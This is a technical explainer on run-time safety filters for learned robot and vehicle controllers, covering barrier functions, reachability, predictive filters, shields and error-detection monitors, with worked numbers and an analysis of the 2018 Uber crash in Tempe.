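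The filter has to work out which commands are safe before each one is due, and engineers have four main ways of doing this. A control barrier function turns the safety requirement into a formula for the limit on each command. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates every recoverable state, usually in advance. A predictive filter searches for an escape plan at each step, and a shield looks up the permitted actions in a table.

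### A limit that tightens near the obstacle

A control barrier function, written h, gives each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, travelling at speed v with brakes that can slow it at b, a suitable function is

h = d − v²/(2b).

The second term is the braking distance, so h is the distance to spare. At 10 m/s with b = 6 m/s², the car needs 8.3 m to stop. If it is 20 m from the obstacle, h is 11.7 m.

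A rule that never let h fall would keep the car safe, but the car could then hardly approach anything. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition that lets h fall quickly while it is large and more slowly as it nears zero:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. With α = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 11.7 m/s when it is 11.7 m, but only at up to 1 m/s when it is 1 m. The permitted rate of fall reaches zero when h does, so h never becomes negative.

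The distance d shrinks at a rate of v, and an acceleration u lengthens the braking distance at a rate of vu/b. So ḣ = −v − vu/b, and solving the condition for u gives

u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table shows this limit for the car at 10 m/s.

| Distance | Distance to spare (h) | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 m | 11.7 m | +1.0 m/s² | +29.0 m/s² |
| 18.3 m | 10.0 m | 0 | +24.0 m/s² |
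| 12.0 m | 3.7 m | −3.8 m/s² | +5.0 m/s² |
| 10.3 m | 2.0 m | −4.8 m/s² | 0 |
| 8.3 m | 0 | −6.0 m/s² | −6.0 m/s² |

A limit of 29 m/s² has no effect, because no car accelerates that fast. At 12 m with α = 1, the car must brake at 3.8 m/s² or harder, whatever the network commands. The required braking never exceeds the 6 m/s² that the brakes can deliver.

The value of α determines how early the filter acts. A car holding its speed has to start slowing when h/v = 1/α, which is 1/α seconds before it reaches the point where only full braking can help. That is one second with α = 1 and 0.2 seconds with α = 5. A small α gives gentle braking but also slows the car for obstacles that the network would have avoided anyway. Simplex with perfect brakes would apply full braking only at 8.3 m.

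For this car, the filter only has to pick the lower of the proposed acceleration and the limit. A robot arm with seven joints needs seven commands, and hundreds of points on its surface must stay clear of obstacles. For the arm, the filter solves a quadratic program, which finds the commands that satisfy every condition and are closest to the proposed ones. The conditions are linear in the commands, so a computer can usually do this within a few milliseconds.

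Some machines need an answer much sooner. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the solution because standard solvers struggle at very high control rates. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured worst-case computation time of 28 microseconds on an electric motor drive with a control period of 150 microseconds.

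Extra state variables add little computation at each step, but they make a suitable h much harder to find beforehand. Distance alone would not work as h for the car, because d is still positive when the car is already too close to stop. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, regard finding a suitable h as the main difficulty with barrier functions when the actuators have limits.

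Even a pendulum needs a carefully chosen barrier function. In *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) consider a pendulum that must stay within an ellipse of angles and speeds. If the ellipse is upright, the speed is zero at the largest allowed angle, and no torque can change the barrier function h at that instant. They make h valid by tilting the ellipse so that it allows less speed away from the vertical than towards it.

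### Calculating every recoverable state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safe states without anyone having to guess a formula. These are all the states from which some series of commands avoids harm, even under the worst disturbances, such as wind, that the engineer allows for. A Simplex monitor's recoverable set is usually smaller, because it includes only the states that one particular backup controller can handle.

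The calculation covers the possible states with a grid and gives each point a number, at first its distance from harm. It then works backwards in time, and at each step it lowers the number at any point from which even the best command leads to a point with a lower number. If a point's number falls to zero, harm within the period considered is unavoidable from there.

The filter looks up the number for the current state. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, which leaves the main controller alone until the state is near the edge of the set. The look-up takes almost no time, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

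The grid calculation typically takes minutes to hours, according to *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026). Engineers have therefore done it once and stored the result, which stops being valid if the road gets icier or the wind stronger than they assumed. Weekly and Bayen wrote a graphics-processor program that can repeat the whole calculation while a machine runs. In their tests, one vehicle tries to collide with another that tries to escape.

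| State variables | Grid points per variable | Total points | Workstation | Embedded computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 133,000 | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
| 3 | 101 | 1.0 million | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| 4 | 31 | 0.9 million | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| 4 | 51 | 6.8 million | 222 ms | |

The workstation could update the set 112 times a second with three variables. With four, it could do so 61 times a second on a coarse grid and 4.5 times a second on a finer one. A coarse grid requires a larger margin, because the filter has to allow for the edge of the set lying anywhere between two grid points. If one variable is a distance of up to 60 m, for example, 31 points are 2 m apart.

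Faster processors won't change how quickly the number of grid points grows as variables are added. A grid with 51 points for each of six variables would have 17.6 billion points and take up 70 GB at four bytes per point, while the workstation's graphics card has 20 GB. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for more than four variables. They measured computing speed but left testing the recalculated set as a filter on a robot to future work, so their results don't show how well such a filter protects a machine.

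### Keeping an escape plan ready

A predictive filter checks a single path through the machine's possible states instead of covering them all. At each step it simulates the proposed command, then searches for further commands that would bring the machine to a small set of states known to be safe, such as standing still. If it finds such a plan, it lets the proposed command through. Otherwise it changes the command just enough for a plan to exist. If the next search fails, the machine can follow the plan it already has.

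The filter needs little computation in advance because, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes, the final safe set can be simple and the search extends it. However, the filter must do a larger calculation at every step. This calculation grows with the number of variables and with how far ahead the filter looks, but usually far more slowly than a grid does.

That calculation can still be slow. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter that moves the planned footholds of a learned walking controller on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. Each cycle took about 200 milliseconds when the filter planned six steps ahead and 400 when it planned eight, even though the calculation ran on an external PC. The robot completed all its hardware runs. The longer plan needed gentler corrections, but a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.6 m in 400 milliseconds, so the shorter plan may be safer near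 people.

Checking a plan is much faster than finding one. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) uses a neural network to propose the plan and a filter that only checks it. For a robot arm, this took 0.25 to 0.69 milliseconds, compared with 5.7 to 39 milliseconds for a solver that calculates the plan. The learned controllers broke a constraint in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes without the filter, and never in the standard tests with it.

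A safe filter can still reject nearly everything. In the same work, a strict rule that each new plan must also have a lower objective value than the old one let through only 4.4 per cent of the arm's proposals. Relaxing the rule in a controlled way raised this to 97.1 per cent.

Simulating a fixed backup controller also takes less computation than searching for a plan. Model predictive shielding does this one control period ahead, much as Simplex does. Kim and colleagues compare it with gatekeeper, which also checks whether the backup could take over later.

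Suppose a car at 25 m/s is 54 m from a stopped van, and its network is already steering into a free lane. The backup controller brakes in a straight line and needs 52.1 m to stop. After another 0.1 seconds only 51.5 m would remain, so model predictive shielding makes the car brake now. If the network's plan would take the car clear of the van after 1.5 seconds, gatekeeper can confirm that braking in the free lane would then be safe and let the network continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper never intervenes when model predictive shielding would not. But gatekeeper needs a prediction of what the network will do for those 1.5 seconds, which is hard to get if the network reacts to camera images.

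When a network offers several plans, it can be unclear which correction is smallest. In one simulation in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026), the unfiltered controller followed the rightward plan it had first favoured and hit a wall. The proposed filter considers all the plans together, looking 1 or 2 seconds ahead. Filtering the plans individually also works, but each one requires its own search.

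### Removing unsafe actions from a list

Some controllers choose from a short list, such as "accelerate", "hold" and "brake", instead of setting a continuous value. A shield removes the unsafe choices. Suppose a cart moves along a track of cells that ends at a wall. Each action changes its speed by +1, 0 or −1 cell per step, and then the cart moves at the new speed. At a speed of 2 with three free cells ahead, accelerating would use all three and leave the cart at the wall, still moving at speed 3. Holding would use two, and the cart could then brake to a stop in the last one. The shield therefore removes only "accelerate". With two free cells, it removes "hold" as well.

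Engineers can calculate the table by starting with every harmless state and deleting any state where every action might lead outside the set. They repeat this until there are no more states to delete. At run time the shield only has to look up the current state, but the table grows with each extra variable, just as a reachability grid does.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by splitting the problem into smaller models that share information, and demonstrates this in test environments for reinforcement learning. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) builds the table from data when nobody has an exact model, and its guarantee is probabilistic. It uses one part of the data to enlarge the safe set and another to certify it, which guards against a set that fits only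 the data used to build it.

### Filters on learned robot controllers

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) adds a barrier filter to a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The model had learned to pick things up but had not been trained to avoid obstacles. The filter protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding.

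The filter calculates h from sensor data because nobody could write it down in advance for a cluttered table. It divides the space into small cubes and solves an equation that makes h zero on every surface and positive in between. Each update took 6.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor with 3 cm cubes throughout, but 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cubes, long enough for a hand moving at 1 m/s to travel 26 cm. Wilkinson and colleagues combined a coarse grid with a fine one around the task, and each update took 8.5 milliseconds.

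In 1,600 simulated episodes, the arm avoided collisions in 91.2 per cent with the filter and 23.1 per cent without it. With a simpler filter that protected only the gripper, it avoided collisions in 73.0 per cent. The arm completed more tasks with the simpler filter (68.1 per cent, against 55.5 per cent with the first), but the share completed without a collision was about the same with both.

The filter can also make the network's task harder. In tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent, partly because the network kept reaching for objects that the filter blocked it from touching. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) argues more generally that each correction can move the robot into situations that its training demonstrations did not include. Its remedy is to collect more varied demonstrations.

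How a filter intervenes also affects whether the machine can do its task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) tested filters on a robot that had to lift an open bag without spilling its contents. A filter that took over only at the last moment prevented spills but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. A smoother barrier filter raised the real robot's rate of lifting the bag without spills from 38 to 80 per cent.

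Predictive methods have produced similar figures at lower rates. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) used a reachability value as a constraint when planning the movements of a seven-joint arm. The arm stayed safe in 80 per cent of runs, compared with 40 per cent for a separate filter and 30 per cent for ordinary predictive control, but even 80 per cent is far too low for a safeguard.

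A ground robot in *ORN-CBF* (2025) filtered its commands with a barrier function that a neural network had learned from synthetic data. Both versions of this filter succeeded in every run, while the predictive controllers succeeded in 20 to 70 per cent of runs.

| Machine | Method | Rate on hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor drive | Barrier function | About 6,700 per second | Wabersich and colleagues |
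| Ground robot | Learned barrier function | 200 per second | *ORN-CBF* |
| Arm with a vision-language-action model | Barrier function | 150 per second, with 40 map updates | Wilkinson and colleagues |
| Seven-joint arm | Predictive control with a reachability value | 20 per second | *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance* |
| Four-legged robot | Predictive filter on footholds | 2.5 to 5 per second | *Shield-Loco* |

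A filter that runs often can still rely on old data. The arm's filter runs every 7 milliseconds, but its map may be 25 milliseconds old by the time the next map arrives, not counting any sensor delay. An obstacle moving at 1 m/s travels 2.5 cm in that time.

### What breaks the guarantee?

The formula for the car assumes that commands take effect immediately, the filter runs continuously, and the brakes, model and measurements are exactly right. Engineers can correct for errors in each assumption, but every correction makes the filter intervene earlier. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the obstacle, with α = 1, the original limit is −2.0 m/s².

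| Problem | Repair | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands take effect 0.2 s late | Use the position 0.2 s ahead | −3.2 m/s² |
| Brakes reach only 4 m/s² in the wet | Set b to 4 | −3.0 m/s² |
| Acceleration may exceed the command by 1 m/s² | Set b to 5 and lower the limit by 1 | −3.5 m/s² |
| The measured distance may be 1 m too long | Subtract 1 m from h | −2.6 m/s² |

*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) describes how a safety filter can compensate for delay. The filter uses the commands sent but not yet carried out to predict the machine's state when the next command takes effect. It can't influence the machine until its first command arrives, so the machine has to start in a state from which it will stay safe until then. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the machine may leave the intended safe set but stays within a somewhat larger one.

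Running the filter in steps causes another problem, because the car can lose the ability to stop in time before the next check. Suppose the filter runs once a second and the car is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, where the filter limits acceleration to +1.0 m/s². After a second at that limit, the car is 9.5 m away at 11 m/s and needs 10.1 m to stop. A filter that checked the predicted state at the end of the step would lower the limit to about +0.75 m/s². With ten checks a second, the car would still have 10.5 m to spare after the first step, so the limit would need very little correction. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) gives a method that accounts for both these steps and uncertain measurements, and extends it to known delays.

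Actuator limits are easy to handle for a car that only brakes in a straight line. For more complicated machines, Kim and colleagues describe a barrier function computed by simulating a backup manoeuvre and taking the smallest safety margin along the way. The backup manoeuvre respects the motors' limits, so the function does too, but it takes more computing at each step. Sometimes no safe command is left, for instance when a ball flies at a robot arm faster than its joints can move. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) then triggers an emergency stop, which may not prevent the collision.

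Alan and colleagues encountered model error with a full-size truck. Their filter kept the truck at a safe distance in simulation, but not in a road experiment in which the vehicle ahead braked hard. The truck's brakes did not deliver exactly the deceleration that the filter commanded. The team measured the difference and added a term that made the truck brake earlier and harder, after which it kept a safe distance. They based this term on test results, so it covers errors of the size they measured.

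Wrong measurements are the hardest to repair. As with Simplex, a margin doesn't help against an obstacle that no sensor detects, and the arm's filter can't protect against an object that slips in the gripper. The safe set can also shrink suddenly when an obstacle comes into view, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out. If the car at 10 m/s first detects an obstacle at 7 m, h is already −1.3 m, and only driving slower beforehand could have helped. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that sensor noise often leaves predictive filters with no solution that meets every constraint.

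*CBF-RL* (2025) deals with noisy measurements by using the filter during training, so that the robot learns safe movements and relies less on a filter afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025) suggests removing the filter after enough training when computing time is short. Training with the filter seems worthwhile, but removing it afterwards leaves the machine without its protection in situations that training missed.

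The margins also add up. If all four problems in the table can occur together, the highest allowed speed for a car 15 m from an obstacle falls from 13.4 m/s to about 8.4 m/s. Measuring how wet the road is could recover some of the lost speed.

### Can a neural network supply the barrier function?

A network can learn h for machines that have too many variables for a grid and no obvious formula. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) notes that one established method for calculating barrier functions generally works only for polynomial equations, while a network has no such restriction. A network is also quick to evaluate, as the ground robot's 200 decisions a second show.

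The objection is that the safeguard is then as hard to trust as the controller it supervises. If the network overestimates h, the filter may let through a command that leads to a crash. The slope of h matters as much as its value, because the filter uses the slope to calculate the limit. Suppose a network gives the correct h for the car at 12 m but makes h fall 20 per cent too steeply with speed. The limit is then −3.2 m/s² instead of −3.8, so the car brakes too gently.

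Training data can make such errors more likely where they do the most harm. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* explains that these networks are often trained on cautious behaviour and are then used to assess a main controller that behaves quite differently.

Engineers can try to verify the learned function, but that brings back the growth in computing time they wanted to avoid. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) certified one small function in 8.76 seconds, but the time grew exponentially with the number of inputs, even for networks with only 10 hidden neurons. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies a closely related kind of function on graphics processors, reports that verification can become intractable as variables are added. The work on linear bound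 propagation verifies larger networks, but with looser bounds.

For a fixed barrier function and a machine with few variables, supporters can fairly reply that slow verification does no harm if it is finished before the machine runs. The argument fails for a robot whose network produces a new barrier function with every observation, because nobody can verify each one in time.

Some designs limit how much depends on the network. The navigation work builds its function so that states already in collision never count as safe, whatever the network learns. The function could still count a state as safe when a collision has become unavoidable. Wabersich and colleagues offer a learned approximation for tight time limits, but their formal guarantee covers only the exact calculation.

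The learned predictive controller for the arm seems a better compromise. Its network proposes a plan, and a conventional model checks it in less than a millisecond. If the plan fails, the arm continues with an older plan that has already passed the check, and loses some performance. Engineers don't have to verify the network, but they still have to make sure the model matches the arm.

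## How quickly can a learned controller's mistake be recognised?

When a steering sensor breaks, engineers count the available time, called the fault tolerant time interval, from the moment it failed. A neural network can mistake a pedestrian for a car while its processors and cables all work and no fault code appears, and it would make the same mistake if it saw the same picture again. The interval then has no obvious starting point.

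In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its automated driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### Errors without faults

Car makers have a separate standard for such errors. ISO 26262, which defines the fault tolerant time interval, assumes that a car is safe as long as everything works as intended. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that remain even then. It lists failure to perceive the surroundings correctly and unexpected decisions by an algorithm among their causes, and describes these as particularly relevant to machine learning.

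The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that either the specification leaves something out or a component can't do its job well enough. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives examples of the second kind, such as a radar with too short a range or a computer that is too slow. ISO acknowledges that one could call these weaknesses design faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies.

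A functional insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car passing a row of parked vehicles. The car can't correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do, because nobody specified that hidden areas may contain people. The triggering condition is a pedestrian standing in one of those areas.

A weakness in a car's learned controller may exist for years before a condition that may last two seconds triggers it. The most useful starting point for a time budget seems to be the first wrong output that this condition causes. An engineer can find that moment in a recording afterwards, but while the car is moving, a safeguard can respond only after a monitor detects that something is wrong.

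Engineers can apply many of the remedies before the journey. In the parked-vehicle example, they can add hidden pedestrians to the training data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers define the operating domain, look for triggering conditions, and turn these into test scenarios. Run-time monitors are most needed for the hazardous scenarios that those tests don't cover.

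### When a confident network is wrong

The simplest monitor uses the reject option, which hands control to a backup when the network's confidence falls below a threshold. This works reasonably well for inputs that lie between two familiar classes, such as a shape that could be a cyclist or a motorcyclist. As Varshney and Alemzadeh warned, however, confidence means little for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

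In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) trained a classifier to decide from two distance readings whether a wall-following robot was turning sharply right. It was correct on almost 100 per cent of the training examples but only 66 per cent of the test examples, and it remained highly confident in regions where it had no examples.

They propose checking how much training data lies near each new input. Their method imagines extra points spread evenly over all possible inputs and builds a decision tree that separates the real examples from the imaginary ones. The tree divides the space into boxes, some crowded with examples and others nearly empty. Each box gets the score

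S = Σ fᵢ × n / (n + wᵢE),

where n is the number of training examples in the box, fᵢ is the importance of input i, and wᵢ is the share of that input's range that the box covers. E is the total number of examples divided by the number of inputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples and two equally important inputs, so E is 500. A box that holds 400 examples and covers a fifth of each range scores 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. A box that holds 10 examples and covers half of each range scores 10/(10 + 250), or about 0.04, so the machine would reject an input that falls in it. Finding the right box takes only a few comparisons, so the check can run in a fast control loop.

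The measured benefit was modest. In one test, a neural network chose among four movements for a robot with 24 sensors. Its answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were right 94.7 per cent of the time. Also requiring a box score of at least 0.6 raised this to 95.1 per cent, but rejected 46 per cent of those answers. The check helped more in a breast cancer diagnosis test, where confident answers were right 91.6 per cent of the time in boxes scoring at least 0.2 and 82.1 per cent of the time in the others.

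These tests were probably too easy to show how well the method recognises unfamiliar inputs. Gu and Easwaran drew the test examples at random from the same data sets as the training examples, so few would have been unfamiliar. They also judged each input separately, so the tests don't show how long a monitor would take to detect that a robot had entered an unfamiliar building.

Other methods estimate the uncertainty of each prediction directly. A Gaussian process gives a standard deviation with every prediction, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times as many examples need a thousand times as much computation.

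### Prediction intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to a model's answer and guarantees a minimum chance that the true value will fall within it. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead. Engineers compare its estimates with the true distances in 99 examples kept out of training, and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 1.5 m, they put a margin of 1.5 m either side of every new estimate. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th.

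A monitor can use the interval to decide when to brake. If the network estimates a distance of 20 m, the true distance should lie between 18.5 and 21.5 m, so the car must be able to stop within 18.5 m.

The guarantee holds for any network, but only if the new case comes from the same mixture of conditions as the 99 examples. If those came from clear days, the interval is unreliable in fog. Gu and Easwaran add that intervals for numerical predictions tend to be about equally wide everywhere. A monitor triggered by a widening interval may therefore fail to detect that the car has reached new conditions.

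Ensuring that errors are rare also takes a great deal of data. A controller that makes ten estimates a second makes 36 million in 1,000 hours. If engineers want only one of those to fall outside its interval, they need about 36 million examples to set the margin. Successive frames from one drive are too alike to count as separate examples. A 90 per cent guarantee needs far fewer examples but allows an average of one miss every second.

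### A second opinion from a lidar

A monitor can also compare the network's output with a separate measurement. If the lidar detects something solid in the lane and the network reports an empty road, the car can brake without anyone knowing why the network was wrong.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design of this kind. Its obstacle detector uses geometry instead of a neural network, and is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. The detector doesn't have to identify the obstacle, since the car should stop for a fallen fridge as well as for a person.

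The condition also limits the car's safe speed. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.8 m high at up to 60 m. The lidar in the paper's main simulation took two measurements a second, so up to half a second may pass before it measures the obstacle. Allowing for that delay, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 60 m if it is travelling at no more than 24 m/s (86 km/h). For an obstacle 0.4 m high, the certain range is only 20 m and the highest safe speed is about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h).

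The earlier design brakes for anything close, including obstacles in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues let the lidar check use the lane boundaries that the learned system finds. The car brakes for a missed obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

They tested this in simulation, running each combination ten times. To imitate the network missing an obstacle, they recorded its commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

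| Arrangement | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: runs completed | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Lidar check without lane information | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Lidar check with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

No car hit the obstacle when it was in the next lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both checks stopped the car, which ended the run. In a separate simulation, the check sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could change the car's route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

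If the lidar check uses the network's lanes, it again depends partly on the network. Suppose that a lane error causes a crash half the time and makes the lidar check fail half the time, and that a missed obstacle causes a crash half the time if nothing intervenes. If the network gets the lane wrong and misses the obstacle, the chance of a crash is 75 per cent without a check, 62.5 per cent with a check that uses lanes, and 50 per cent with a check that ignores them.

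Bansal and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to assume the lane information is correct, much as one assumes the brakes work, because a car with wrong lane information is already in danger. They allow the check to use only outputs that neither feed into the network's obstacle detection nor depend on it. But both outputs come from the same network and sensors, so one patch of fog could spoil them together, whereas brakes and obstacle detection rarely fail from a common cause.

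The guarantee also requires working sensors and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road. The simulations took place in clear daylight without traffic. Because the missed obstacles were arranged in advance, the results don't measure how often a real network misses one.

### What does a low rate of false alarms cost?

When a monitor relies on a noisy score, setting it to raise alarms earlier also produces more false alarms. A car that braked at every slightly odd frame would often brake needlessly. Waiting for more frames makes the alarm more reliable, but the car keeps moving in the meantime.

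Statisticians have a standard test for this, the cumulative sum. Suppose a monitor's score averages 0 in familiar conditions, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages δ after conditions change. For each score x, the monitor calculates how many times more likely that score would be after the change than before it. The natural logarithm of this ratio is

δx − δ²/2.

The monitor adds up these values, resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold h.

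In familiar conditions, the multiplied ratios average 1, so the chance that luck alone ever carries them from a fresh start to eʰ is at most e⁻ʰ. On average the monitor needs at least eʰ samples before a false alarm. If engineers want an average of γ samples between false alarms, they can set h = ln(γ). After the change, the sum rises by an average of D per sample, where D measures how much information each sample carries about the change. The delay is therefore about

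ln(γ) / D samples,

and for a shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2.

At ten samples a second, one false alarm per 1,000 hours means that γ is 36 million and ln(γ) is 17.4. A shift of one standard deviation gives D = 0.5, so the delay is about 35 samples, or 3.5 seconds.

| Shift in the score | One false alarm per hour | One per 1,000 hours | One per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 8.4 s | 13.9 s | 19.4 s |
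| 1 | 2.1 s | 3.5 s | 4.9 s |
| 2 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 seconds to the detection delay when the score shifts by one standard deviation. Doubling the shift cuts the delay to a quarter. Engineers therefore gain more from a score that clearly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs than from tolerating more false alarms. They will usually need a low false-alarm rate too, because even at one false alarm per 1,000 hours, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would have 100 false alarms a day.

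Adding up the evidence from successive scores greatly shortens the delay in detection. A monitor that judged each score separately would need a threshold of about 5.4 standard deviations to keep the same rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours. After a shift of three standard deviations, only about one score in 130 would exceed that threshold, so the average delay would be 13 seconds instead of 0.4.

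The formula assumes that each sample is independent of the last. Camera frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so ten of them may carry little more information than one. Real delays will therefore often be longer than the formula predicts, even with a faster camera.

It also assumes that the engineers know the size of the shift. If they design the sum for a shift of three standard deviations and the real one is only one, each sample adds 3 × 1 − 4.5 = −1.5 on average, so the sum keeps falling and the monitor will probably never raise the alarm. Designing for a shift of one is safer. If the real shift is three, the sum then rises by 2.5 per sample and reaches the threshold in about 0.7 seconds, which is 0.3 seconds later than if it had been designed for three.

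### The crash in Tempe

The Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 m away. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Time before impact | Classification | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Predicted no path into the car's lane |
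| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Treated it as stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Treated it as stationary, then as travelling in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternated between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Treated it as stationary, then as travelling in the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and began a one-second wait |
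| 0.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | | The operator took the steering wheel |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it had no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. A cumulative sum would also be useless if it went back to zero each time the classification changed.

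Uber had added the one-second wait because it feared false alarms. When the system detected an emergency, it delayed its planned braking for that second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had reason to worry, because other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the 18 months before the crash while the automated system was driving, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of those cars had braked unnecessarily.

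Waiting one more second can greatly reduce false alarms. In the cumulative sum, ten more independent samples with D = 0.5 allow the threshold to be raised by 5, which makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. However, the car travelled about 19 m during its one-second delay, and the operator got no alert when the delay began.

Even without the wait, the system recognised the danger too late for the braking its designers allowed. They limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 m to stop, so braking had to begin about 2.2 seconds before the impact. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, only about 22 m remained.

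If the car had braked at once within those limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times gravity on that road. Braking that hard at once would have stopped it in about 21 m, possibly just in time. When the wait ended, less than 4 m remained. The software was also designed not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a collision, so it would not do so just to make the impact less severe.

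An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have given the operator less than the 1.5 seconds that a surprised driver needs to react. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, but the actual operator was looking down until about a second before impact.

The car also had a simpler check, Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radars would interfere and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its system on. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before the impact, and the brakes would have acted 1.4 seconds before it. In the simulations, the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the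 other three.

Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, Thatcham Research, a British car-testing organisation, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

After the crash, Uber removed the wait, kept the positions of reclassified objects, allowed braking force to build up four times as fast, and left Volvo's system on. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records Uber's statement that false alarms did not increase. But Uber was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, a much easier test than driving in Tempe at 45 mph.

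Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software. The company reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The engineers knew about the crash when they made some of the changes to the software, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle another situation they had not anticipated.

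### Matching the alarm to the time available

A monitor can respond mildly at first and wait for more evidence before responding severely. For a shift of one standard deviation, it could release the accelerator after 2.1 seconds, at a threshold that gives one false alarm per hour, and brake after 3.5 seconds, at a threshold that gives one per 1,000 hours. Releasing the accelerator needlessly does little harm, but braking hard needlessly can cause a crash. In Tempe, the system could have sounded an alert or begun to slow gently while the classifications kept changing, though nobody has reported how often harmless objects would trigger the same response.

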